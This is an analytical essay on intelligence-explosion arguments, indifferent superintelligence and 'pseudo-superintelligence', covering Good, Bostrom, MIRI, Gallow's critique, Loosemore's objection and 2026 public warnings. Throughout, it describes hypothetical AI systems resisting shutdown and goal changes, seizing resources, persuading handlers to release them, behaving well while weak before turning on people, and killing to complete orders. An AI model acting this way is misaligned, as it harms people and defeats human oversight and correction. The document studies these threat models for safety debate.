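# Indifferent superintelligence and pseudo-superintelligence as dangers of an intelligence explosion

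## What is meant by an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and pseudo-superintelligence

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability caused by machines improving machines. Writers on the subject usually expect it to end in superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all fields that matter. Many researchers hold that the main danger is a superintelligence whose goals take no account of people. Others worry more about machines that only look superintelligent, or about the people who would command them, and some expect no explosion at all. These groups often use the same words for different things, which makes their disagreement harder to follow.

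### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design machines better than people do. The machines it designed would in turn be better designers, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

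The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out one step of this argument in *The Singularity*. Suppose people design the first such machine. It can design a better machine than any that people can design. Because people designed it, it can therefore design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, as long as more intelligent machines are better at designing machines and each machine uses its abilities.

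Chalmers then put the argument in a stricter form. He used "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" to mean one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that AI will come before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the timetable is much looser than "explosion" suggests. Each premise applies only "absent defeaters", which include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention, so the argument would still be sound if people decided to prevent these developments.

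Good's argument implies a series of ever better machines, but not how large each improvement is or how long it takes. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010), a paper for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two opposing pressures on the pace. Each improvement makes machines better at finding more improvements, but the easiest improvements come first. Chalmers also distinguishes Good's explosion from a "speed explosion", in which the machines only get faster. Either could happen without the other. If speed doubles after every two years of the machines' own working time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the doubling at some point.

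The argument also assumes that a machine can be more or less intelligent. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that anyone can rank minds on a single scale without arbitrary choices about which tasks count and how much. Without such a scale, they point out, intelligence can't grow exponentially. In a 2012 blog post, also called *The Singularity*, Danaher follows Chalmers in arguing that some self-amplifying ability is enough, such as the ability to do science, and this can serve as a reply. It seems right, since the loop needs only skill at designing machines. But runaway growth in that skill would not necessarily bring runaway growth in other abilities.

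Good saw both promise and danger in ultraintelligent machines. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. He famously called it the last invention people need ever make. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote this line tend to drop the condition at the end, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat also found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because he thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines. He worried about rivalry between countries at least as much as about the machines' goals.

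### Superintelligence, and why it has to be broad

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect that far outdoes the most capable people in nearly every field, "including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats the wording of Bostrom's 2014 book, which defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious, and whether it runs on one computer, on a network or on cultured brain tissue.

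This definition of superintelligence excludes Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it was good only at chess, as Bostrom explains in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It also excludes companies and the scientific community. They do things no individual could, but they are not single intellects, and nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

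The definition covers every intellectual activity, which guarantees that the machine is better than people at designing machines, as Good's loop requires. A narrower machine might also start the loop. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports one researcher's suggestion that AI research may be the only job anyone needs to automate. Breadth matters even more for the danger. Bostrom supposes that the first superintelligence might be able to thwart any attempt to stop it, and that one confined to an isolated computer might persuade its handlers to let it out. That would take planning and social skill, which a chess program lacks, as well as technical brilliance.

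*From AGI to ASI*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines superintelligence more strictly, as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Roughly, if tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts worked on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, a superintelligence would reliably beat them in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify. A collective of millions of copies of one model can, which is a little hard to reconcile with Bostrom's requirement of a single integrated intellect. According to the paper, even a system that meets this definition would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

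Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any machine will fit such definitions, because they expect capable systems to keep odd gaps where people still outperform them. If so, a machine might fall short of the definition because of a few weaknesses that have no bearing on whether people could stop it. Bostrom's definition describes the clearest case of a dangerous machine, but a machine that doesn't meet it isn't necessarily safe.

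### What it means for a machine to have a goal

A machine's goals are the outcomes its choices favour. Yudkowsky and colleagues note that inspecting Deep Blue could not have shown that it would beat Kasparov, but might have shown that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. Winning was its goal in this sense, and having that goal did not require it to enjoy victory or experience anything. Chalmers also sets consciousness aside. He measures intelligence by behaviour because, he argues, superintelligent outputs would transform the world whatever lay behind them.

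A machine's goals are indifferent if they give no weight, positive or negative, to human welfare. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out more generally that a machine may have other uses for the energy and materials people need to live. Harm to people would then be a side effect of pursuing its goals. The argument for alarm adds two claims: the orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, and instrumental convergence, that most final goals give a capable agent reason to survive and to gain resources and power.

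A malicious machine would have human suffering or death as its goal, so it would hunt for survivors. An indifferent machine would have no reason to, unless the survivors were in its way or had something it could use. Yudkowsky and colleagues treat the idea of resentful robots rebelling as science fiction. Danaher's term "unfriendliness" covers both malice and indifference, since he applies it to machines with goals opposed to human goals and to machines that merely act against human goals.

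Obedience to a bad order differs from both because a person wants the harm. Bostrom distinguishes creators who build a superintelligence to serve only themselves from well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in its goals. The selfish creators get the machine they intended, so there is no misalignment (a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intended). Better engineering would only make the machine serve them more reliably.

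Some cases fall in between. *The super is in the equipment not the intelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001*, had only ordinary intelligence. HAL had orders to complete the mission and to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, and it killed them to do both. Nobody had ordered it to kill, and it bore the crew no grudge.

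### Three things "pseudo-superintelligence" can mean

"Pseudo-superintelligence" is a rare term with no settled definition, so people who use it could mean quite different machines. Broadly, it describes a system that looks superintelligent but lacks the breadth or understanding that superintelligence implies. The closest published term may be "pseudo-intelligence", which Salon's *An AI that can "write" is feeding delusions* (2023) applied to GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI.

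One kind of pseudo-superintelligence is a machine that is superhuman in only a few fields. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls such machines "savant" systems, a term Chilson and Schwitzgebel adopt for machines that far exceed people at some things and fall well short at others. An example would be a program that designs viruses better than any biologist but cannot plan a dinner. Such a system lacks range, but its abilities can be real and dangerous.

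Another case is a powerful system that does not understand what people meant. For example, the operators of a national power grid might tell a control system to keep demand below supply, and it might obey literally by cutting off the hospitals. From outside, this looks just like indifference, but an indifferent system would understand what the operators wanted and give it no weight. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be able to work out the real intention behind a request, so in his view a machine that could not do this would not qualify as one. It is harder to say whether a machine that could work out the intention would also act on it.

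The term "pseudo-superintelligence" can also describe a system that people wrongly trust as if it were superintelligent. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a study of language technology in emergencies, gives the example of people who must reach speakers of other languages and have no interpreter. To provide something rather than nothing, they turn to a machine translation system that seems superhuman. Confusing support for a language with good support for it can have dire consequences. A researcher writing in Scientific American uses the word "epistemia" for the underlying mistake of taking fluent text as a sign of truth. This danger can arise even if the machine has no goals and no great ability, because most of the fault lies in the judgement of the people who rely on it.

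A single product could fit all these descriptions, but showing that it fits one does not show that it fits another. One silly error also does not prove that a system is fake. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn sceptics not to infer a general lack of intelligence from a bizarre failure on one task, and enthusiasts not to infer broad ability from a high score on one test.

### What "the central danger" can mean

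Someone who calls indifferent superintelligence the central danger may mean that it is the most likely route to catastrophe. Judging that claim requires comparing it with other dangers. Chalmers lists the end of the human race, an arms race of warring machines and the power to destroy the planet among the dangers. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 respondents, most of them AI researchers, about the long-run effect of machines that could do most human jobs. On average, the respondents gave an 18% chance of an existential catastrophe and a 52% chance of a good or extremely good result. Müller and Bostrom did not ask how the catastrophe would come about, so the 18% covers every route and doesn't show which is most likely.

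The claim may instead be that this route has the worst outcome, however unlikely it is. Extinction leaves nobody to recover, which is a strong reason to think it is the worst outcome. But it may not be, because a cruel ruler with an obedient superintelligence could keep people alive in misery, which an indifferent machine would have no reason to do.

The claim may instead be that people must solve this problem before they can solve the others. Bostrom's 2003 paper supports this order. It argues that a superintelligence with good goals could help with other threats to human survival, such as war fought with advanced nanotechnology, and concludes that the way to minimise the overall risk is to build one, with great care, as soon as possible. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) reverses the order. It argues that a superintelligence must by definition excel at biotechnology, so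 software with that one dangerous skill has to exist first, though the two might arrive in the same system on the same day. Bostrom's example of selfish creators also shows a gap in the claim about order, because a team that learned to give a machine exactly the goals it intended would still have to decide whom the machine serves.

These claims are separate, since a researcher can think that terrorists with a savant system are the more likely cause of a disaster and still want to solve the problem of indifferent goals first.

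### The views and where they part

El Louadi (2025), a critic of recent warnings, describes the classic case for alarm in *Humanity in the Age of AI* as a chain from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. People who see indifferent goals as the main danger accept the whole chain. One group of opponents replies that a machine that wrecks the world over a badly stated goal is not superintelligent. Another thinks systems well short of superintelligence are dangerous enough. Some in policy circles would add, as O'Shaughnessy (2023) does in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, that the risks of AI are "often more evolutionary than revolutionary". A third group expects no explosion. Others accept the explosion but count misaligned goals as one of several dangers it would bring.

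Much of this depends on whether capable systems acquire goals that nobody intended, whether superhuman skill in some fields leads to general superintelligence, and whether an indifferent superintelligence would defeat humanity and leave no one alive.

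## The case that indifferent goals are the main danger

### The premises

The case that indifferent goals are the main danger predates today's AI systems. In March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro told a conference that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicts that the robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources so that it could play more chess. In the paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he called such tendencies "drives" because he expected them to appear in advanced systems of any design unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

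Bostrom reworked these ideas into two general claims, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). His 2014 book *Superintelligence* added a third claim, that an early superintelligence could take control of all the earth's resources, including people. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's reasoning, he concluded from these three claims that extinction is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion.

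Omohundro and Bostrom mostly wrote about designers who put a goal into a machine. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adapts the argument to machines that companies train. It has four premises:

1. Machine ability does not stop at the human level.
2. Very capable machines pursue goals.
3. Current training methods give those machines goals that their makers did not intend.
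4. A machine with the wrong goals at that level of ability would be lethal.

MIRI concludes that if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *IABIED Book Review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, breaks the book's argument into four claims: general intelligence is powerful enough to remake the world, superintelligence is possible and probably near, giving a superintelligence humane values is extremely hard, and a superintelligence without such values would kill everybody. The reviewer concentrates on the third claim because sophisticated critics dispute it most.

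MIRI cites the record of narrow systems as evidence that ability does not stop at the human level. Within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of human play and was far better than any human player after three days. Machines also have physical advantages over brains. A transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. Developers can sometimes give a machine ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. Machine ability is therefore unlikely to stop naturally at the level of the best human scientists, though this evidence doesn't show how quickly machines would pass it.

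MIRI argues that finishing any long task in a world full of surprises takes both flexibility and persistence. Its small-scale example is the chess program Stockfish, which never goes easy on an opponent and switches to another plan when the opponent blocks its first. Customers will pay for machines that finish long tasks, so companies will build machines that pursue goals. But such a machine would persist against every kind of obstacle. If it is moving a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is, and so is an engineer who reaches for the off switch.

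Omohundro had a more abstract argument for the same claim. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel, and anyone who notices can charge it for each leg. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to find and remove such flaws until it behaved like an ideal economic agent. Such an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

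In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) report two philosophers' reply that avoiding exploitation is less closely linked to maximising expected utility than this argument assumes. They also cite the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that people can and should build advanced systems without goals of the relevant kind. The commercial argument seems stronger. It doesn't depend on a theorem about ideal agents, and even if Drexler is right about what people can build, companies are trying to build systems that do have such goals.

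The claim that training produces the wrong goals depends on how developers make modern systems. They choose a training procedure and a way of scoring behaviour, and an automatic process then adjusts the system until it scores well, so nobody writes the goals in. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, the problem of picking the right goal to train for, from inner alignment, the problem of getting any chosen goal into the machine at all.

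Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate inner alignment with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it made people like sweet food and sex, which used to correlate with having descendants, rather than care about descendants above all. Once people had the technology, they invented contraception and sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. A machine might likewise learn to pursue something that only correlated with a good score during training, and the difference between its goal and the intended one might show only when it had more options.

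MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem. In Bostrom's 2003 version of the paperclip story, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in the machine's goal, but MIRI thinks developers are extremely far from being able to give a superintelligence any goal of their choosing, even a mistaken one. MIRI grants that training is much less random than natural selection, which weakens the comparison with evolution. How often trained systems end up with unintended goals has to be determined by experiment. The claim that such goals would be lethal depends on Bostrom's two theses.

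### The orthogonality thesis

In the orthogonality thesis, final goals are things an agent pursues for their own sake. Bostrom defines intelligence here as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine that is good at finding plans can find them for any purpose, whether curing a disease or counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not have room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

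The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every truth about ethics and have no motivation to act on it. But Bostrom doesn't need Hume to be right. Even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine might be superb at planning and lack the faculty needed to understand them.

Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to distinguish being intelligent from being reasonable. Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, but notes that the man could plan his painful Tuesdays flawlessly. Philosophers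 who reject the thesis usually define intelligence more broadly, to include the ability to reflect on one's own goals. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point with a story about intelligent birds who feel that a nest ought to contain a prime number of stones, as strongly as most people feel that murder is wrong.

The thesis is about what is possible, though people on both sides sometimes treat it as a forecast. It allows for a superintelligence devoted to human welfare as well as one devoted to sand. Bostrom adds that a goal such as calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than a set of human values, which is what makes the thesis alarming. That claim was more convincing when people imagined programmers writing goals by hand. Bales and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that the goals of real systems will reflect their makers' intentions, their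 training material and the limits of the technology. If so, the thesis could be true but have little bearing on the machines people actually build. If the thesis is true, we can't assume that a sufficiently clever machine will be kind, but that doesn't establish how likely it is to be indifferent.

### Instrumental convergence and the paperclip machine

An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom lists five that he expects intelligent agents to pursue almost regardless of their final goals: surviving, keeping their final goals, improving their own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

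Bostrom's paperclip machine shows how each of these subgoals follows from a goal that has nothing to do with people. If people switch the machine off, it makes no more paperclips, so it has a reason to stay on. If they change its goal to staples, the future will contain fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent that too, even though staples would satisfy its new goal. Bostrom made this point in 2003 by saying that a friend who tries to become someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend. The machine could also make more paperclips with better planning, better factories, and more metal and energy, including what people use. It need not feel any urge to survive. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" for this reason, and remarked that nobody would say a typical person has a drive to file a tax return.

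He attached more qualifications to this list than people usually repeat. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect one particular copy, as long as something with the same goal survives. An agent may deliberately change its goals to make its promises credible, or drop part of them because storing them takes too much memory. Extra intelligence is worth having only if its benefits outweigh the resources it uses. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Rivals of similar power also complicate the reasoning, because a machine that arrives late may find nothing left to take.

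A modest goal offers less protection than it seems to. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it has made 32, or that they all meet the specification, so it could use more resources to check. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the machine keeps checking, and keeps acquiring resources for it, as long as nothing else would serve the goal better.

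MIRI describes three ways in which such behaviour could kill people. A machine might use the air, water, food and sunlight that people depend on. It might kill people to stop them from building a rival machine with different goals. Or it might expand its industry so quickly that waste and heat made the earth uninhabitable, even if it never regarded people as a threat.

The machine might also behave well for a long time. Bostrom points out that a machine devoted to the digits of pi would cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying people, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". A machine's good behaviour while it is too weak to do without people is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave later.

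### Dividing 100 units

A small calculation shows what it means for a goal to leave people out. Suppose a machine controls 100 units of resources. It spends p units on its own aim and leaves h units for human needs, so p + h = 100. It compares possible divisions by the score

p + wh

where w is the weight it gives to human needs. If w is below 1, moving a unit from people to the machine's aim loses w and gains 1, so the score goes up by 1 − w. This is true of every unit, so the machine goes on moving them until h is zero. Even a machine with w = 0.99, which cares almost as much about people as about paperclips, leaves people nothing.

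Now suppose that each extra unit adds less than the one before, as a tenth meal adds less than a first. One score of this kind is

√p + w√h

This score is highest when one more unit would add the same amount whether it went to people or to the machine's aim. That happens when 1/(2√p) = w/(2√h), which simplifies to h/p = w². With w = 0.1, h/p is 0.01, so people get about 1 of the 100 units and the machine's aim gets the rest.

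| Weight on human needs (w) | Units left for people under p + wh | Units left for people under √p + w√h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | about 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0 | about 49.5 |

A machine that hated people would have a negative w and, like an indifferent machine, would leave them nothing in this division. The two machines would act differently if people had something the machine couldn't use. Suppose 10 of the 100 units are useless for making paperclips, and take the simpler score, p + wh. If w is 0, the score is the same whether people keep those 10 units or lose them, so the machine would give up nothing to take them away. If w is −0.5, people's enjoyment of the 10 units lowers the score by 5, so the machine would give up to 5 units of its own to destroy them. If w is 0.1, it would give up to 1 unit to protect them. In practice, a machine with advanced technology could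 find a use for nearly everything, so an indifferent one would leave people very little.

Diminishing returns help people only if the score gives people some weight. If w is 0 and the machine values its own aim at √p, the hundredth unit still adds a little to the score, so the machine takes it, much as the machine with 32 paperclips keeps checking. But if w is even slightly above 0, people get something. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power but don't obliterate every competitor, perhaps because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

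Whether a small share is enough depends on what the 100 units are. If they are the earth's resources and people need 5 of them to survive, w has to be about 0.23. If they are the whole output of the sun, 1 unit is far more sunlight than reaches the earth today.

People might also keep some resources because the machine profits from trading with them. In economics, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone who is worse. MIRI replies that this stops being true once the stronger party can gain more by taking than by trading. Its example is that after the car arrived, people stopped "trading" with horses and turned many of the surplus animals into glue.

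### Gallow's test of instrumental convergence

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) uses decision theory to find out how much of instrumental convergence is true. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown, and begins by separating two claims that Bostrom treats as one. It may well be true that resources would be useful to Sia if she had them, but it doesn't follow that she will try to get them. A billion dollars would help Gallow with his own projects, but he is not at all likely to pursue it, because of the time it would take and the chance of failing. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources or improve her mind would only delay the delivery.

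Some defenders reply that a superintelligence could get resources at so little cost that it would hardly ever be worth going without. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that Sia's costs are low is assuming something about her desires. That is a fair point, but for a machine engaged in any large physical project, time and energy are costs, and better technology reduces them.

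Gallow then makes the claim about pursuit precise by representing Sia's desires as utilities, drawn at random for every way the world could turn out. The utilities all have the same expected value, each is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and knowing one doesn't help predict the others. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone. Gallow also proves that in a single decision with n options, she chooses each with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, provided that she can care about her own acts as well as their results. With three options, that is at least 25% each, so none can be more than 50% likely.

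He did find some convergence. If the random numbers follow a bell curve, Sia leans towards acts whose results are more certain. She also leans towards keeping her desires. In his example, Sia will later choose between prizes a and b, and changing her desires now would make her choose a. Keeping them gets her whichever of two outcomes she likes better, while changing them gets her a third outcome. When the numbers for all three outcomes come from the same distribution, the better of the first two beats the third two times out of three.

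For a similar reason, she tends to choose options that leave her more options later. Suppose she can take today's prize or wait, and she expects that if she waits she can pick the one she likes best from nine others. Today's prize has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite of the ten, so she will probably wait.

None of these leanings amounts to a desire for survival or power. The leaning towards more choices can favour Russian roulette over a safe option that ends the game, if surviving a round gives Sia another choice. A world without people might offer her fewer choices, since other agents force her to make decisions. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone who has to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains grains of truth but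 is "mostly false".

Bales and colleagues object that this result depends on drawing the desires at random. Real systems will have particular kinds of desires, and some kinds give a system much more reason to acquire resources than random desires do. A machine trained to maximise a company's profits, or to prove as many theorems as possible, can nearly always serve that aim better with more money and computers. Almost none of Gallow's random desires are like this, because they assign a value to each possible world separately and can favour an act for its own sake.

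This is a good reply, but it gives defenders more to prove. MIRI argues that most possible goals would be very bad for people, and compares hoping for a good outcome to hoping to win a lottery. Anyone who treats a machine's goals as a lottery has to answer Gallow's mathematics. Defenders can avoid the mathematics by arguing that training favours large, open-ended aims, but they then need evidence about training. Gallow ends by asking for empirical work on what desires AI systems are likely to have.

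Other critics dispute single items on Bostrom's list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the item Gallow found best supported, that a rational agent has to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal doesn't fail to take the means to it, because by then it is no longer the agent's goal. Someone replying on LessWrong grants that a machine could be built that way but thinks people will probably build machines that judge the future by the goals they have now, since people roughly do this themselves and nobody has a good plan for a very useful machine that doesn't. The legal scholar Peter Salib, whom Bales and colleagues cite, doubts that machines would seek to improve themselves, because a machine might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. Omohundro had noticed the same risk but expected machines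 to handle it by modifying themselves very carefully.

Sharadin (2024) raises a more general difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Whether resources promote a goal depends on what it means to promote a goal, and Sharadin argues that neither of two leading accounts of promotion supports the dangerous form of the instrumental convergence thesis.

Even after these objections, if a machine has a large and lasting aim and can easily get more resources, it has strong reasons to get them and to stop people from interfering. Bostrom's own account is close to this, since he says that agents without the technology to get resources easily may often find that more resources are not worth the effort. The danger then depends partly on whether companies will make machines with such aims. They are certainly trying to make machines that finish long and difficult projects.

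### Why holders of the view call this danger central

Most people who worry about indifferent goals accept that powerful machines bring other dangers too. They single this one out partly because it does not depend on who builds the machine. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not worried about bad actors misusing a superintelligence, because a bad actor couldn't control it either. MIRI compares superintelligence to a suicide bomb that kills its maker along with everyone else, whether the maker is a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship. This is a strong reason to think that the problem of goals comes first, since even a tyrant who wants to rule through a superintelligence needs one that obeys. But the argument applies only to machines too capable for anyone to control, and a weaker system can still obey a terrorist.

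They also think that people would get only one attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, and MIRI describes modern AI methods as failing repeatedly and improving, but nobody could learn from a first failure that killed everyone. Tests on a weaker or confined machine may not help much, because a machine with no chance of taking over is in a different situation from one that has a chance. MIRI compares this to trying to find out whether a person would abuse power by watching them play a board game when they know you are watching.

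The probability is more open to doubt. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in soon. If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only about 41% (0.8⁴). For that to reach 90%, each premise would need a chance of about 97%. Extinction could also happen in another way, but then indifferent goals would not be the cause. The comparison with a lottery doesn't justify that much confidence, because developers aim for particular goals, however badly, rather than choosing them at random.

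A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* objects that MIRI's case relies heavily on a very fast rise in AI ability. The commenter argues that if people had three years to work with nearly human-level machines before those machines became clearly superintelligent, it would be much harder to tell whether machines would take over.

But indifferent goals can be the main danger at a probability far below 90%, as long as the other dangers are less likely or less final. Even 10% would be a serious risk, since most people would refuse to board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has said that 10% is a reasonable figure to give governments for the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, though MIRI also quotes him as putting the threat above 50%. Bales and colleagues cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate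 of more than 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2070.

### Who said so in 2026

In September 2026 this argument reached a much larger public. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes him as saying that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that many executives and senior researchers say so in private but choose milder words for the press. His post received more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

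Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with Coxon within a day. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to TechSpot, he also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He considered the risk from current systems low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*).

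Hubinger has unusually good access to the evidence, and his employer stands to lose from what he said, so his estimate deserves some weight. But it is a personal judgement, not the output of a model anyone can check. It covers every way AI might kill everyone, although his remark about alignment suggests he was thinking mainly of machines with the wrong goals. It is also much lower than MIRI's estimate. Coxon's complaint is as much about the companies as about the machines, and he could be right that the companies are racing recklessly even if the argument from indifferent goals is wrong.

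In the summer of 2026, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers (2026) reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he did so because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and was very worried that AI could kill everyone. In early September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which is meant to bring mathematicians into the field. He readily admits that a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better theory, especially in the short term.

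The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to join the institute's scientific advisory panel, though he did not share Tsimerman's level of concern because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He has since read Yudkowsky and Soares's book and found it better than he expected, but he remains far too uncertain to recommend a position. He argues that the problem is still worth working on because, if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million.

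## The objection that a truly superintelligent machine would understand what people meant

Many critics think the best-known stories about dangerous AI contradict themselves. In these stories, a machine is clever enough to defeat all of humanity but thinks that people who ask for happiness want drugs pumped into their veins. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called this the "singularity paradox". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote his summary that people fear superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess common sense". Some critics conclude that a machine that wrecks the world by pursuing a badly stated goal isn't superintelligent, because a real superintelligence would understand what people meant.

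### The nanny with the dopamine drip

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore gave the fullest version of the objection in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The title refers to an example from the psychologist Gary Marcus, in which an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. MIRI had published a similar story, in which a superintelligence rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars, because this is easier than building a world that suits the brains they have. Loosemore remarked that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this.

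The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had made the same complaint in 2006 about an example of Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky imagined a neural network that had learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. If a superintelligence used this network to measure happiness, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, because the network might count those as smiles too. Hibbard replied that such a machine would be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

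Loosemore traced these stories to an assumption he called the "doctrine of logical infallibility". A machine that follows the doctrine can assign probabilities to uncertain beliefs. But once it has concluded that the drip is the best way to serve its goal, no evidence that its reasoning went wrong will make it reconsider.

He then argued that no superintelligence could follow the doctrine. It would know that its own reasoning can fail, because abstract concepts have imprecise boundaries, probabilities can be wrong, and limited computing power forces it to cut its searches short. Suppose the programmers tell it that the drip plan is such a failure, caused by a design error that has made it act against their intentions. The plan can only go ahead if the machine answers "I don't care". It would then be acting as if its conclusions were infallible while knowing that they are not. Loosemore thought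 no coherent intelligence could function with that contradiction, let alone one that nobody could stop. He expected the machine to notice the problem and redesign itself.

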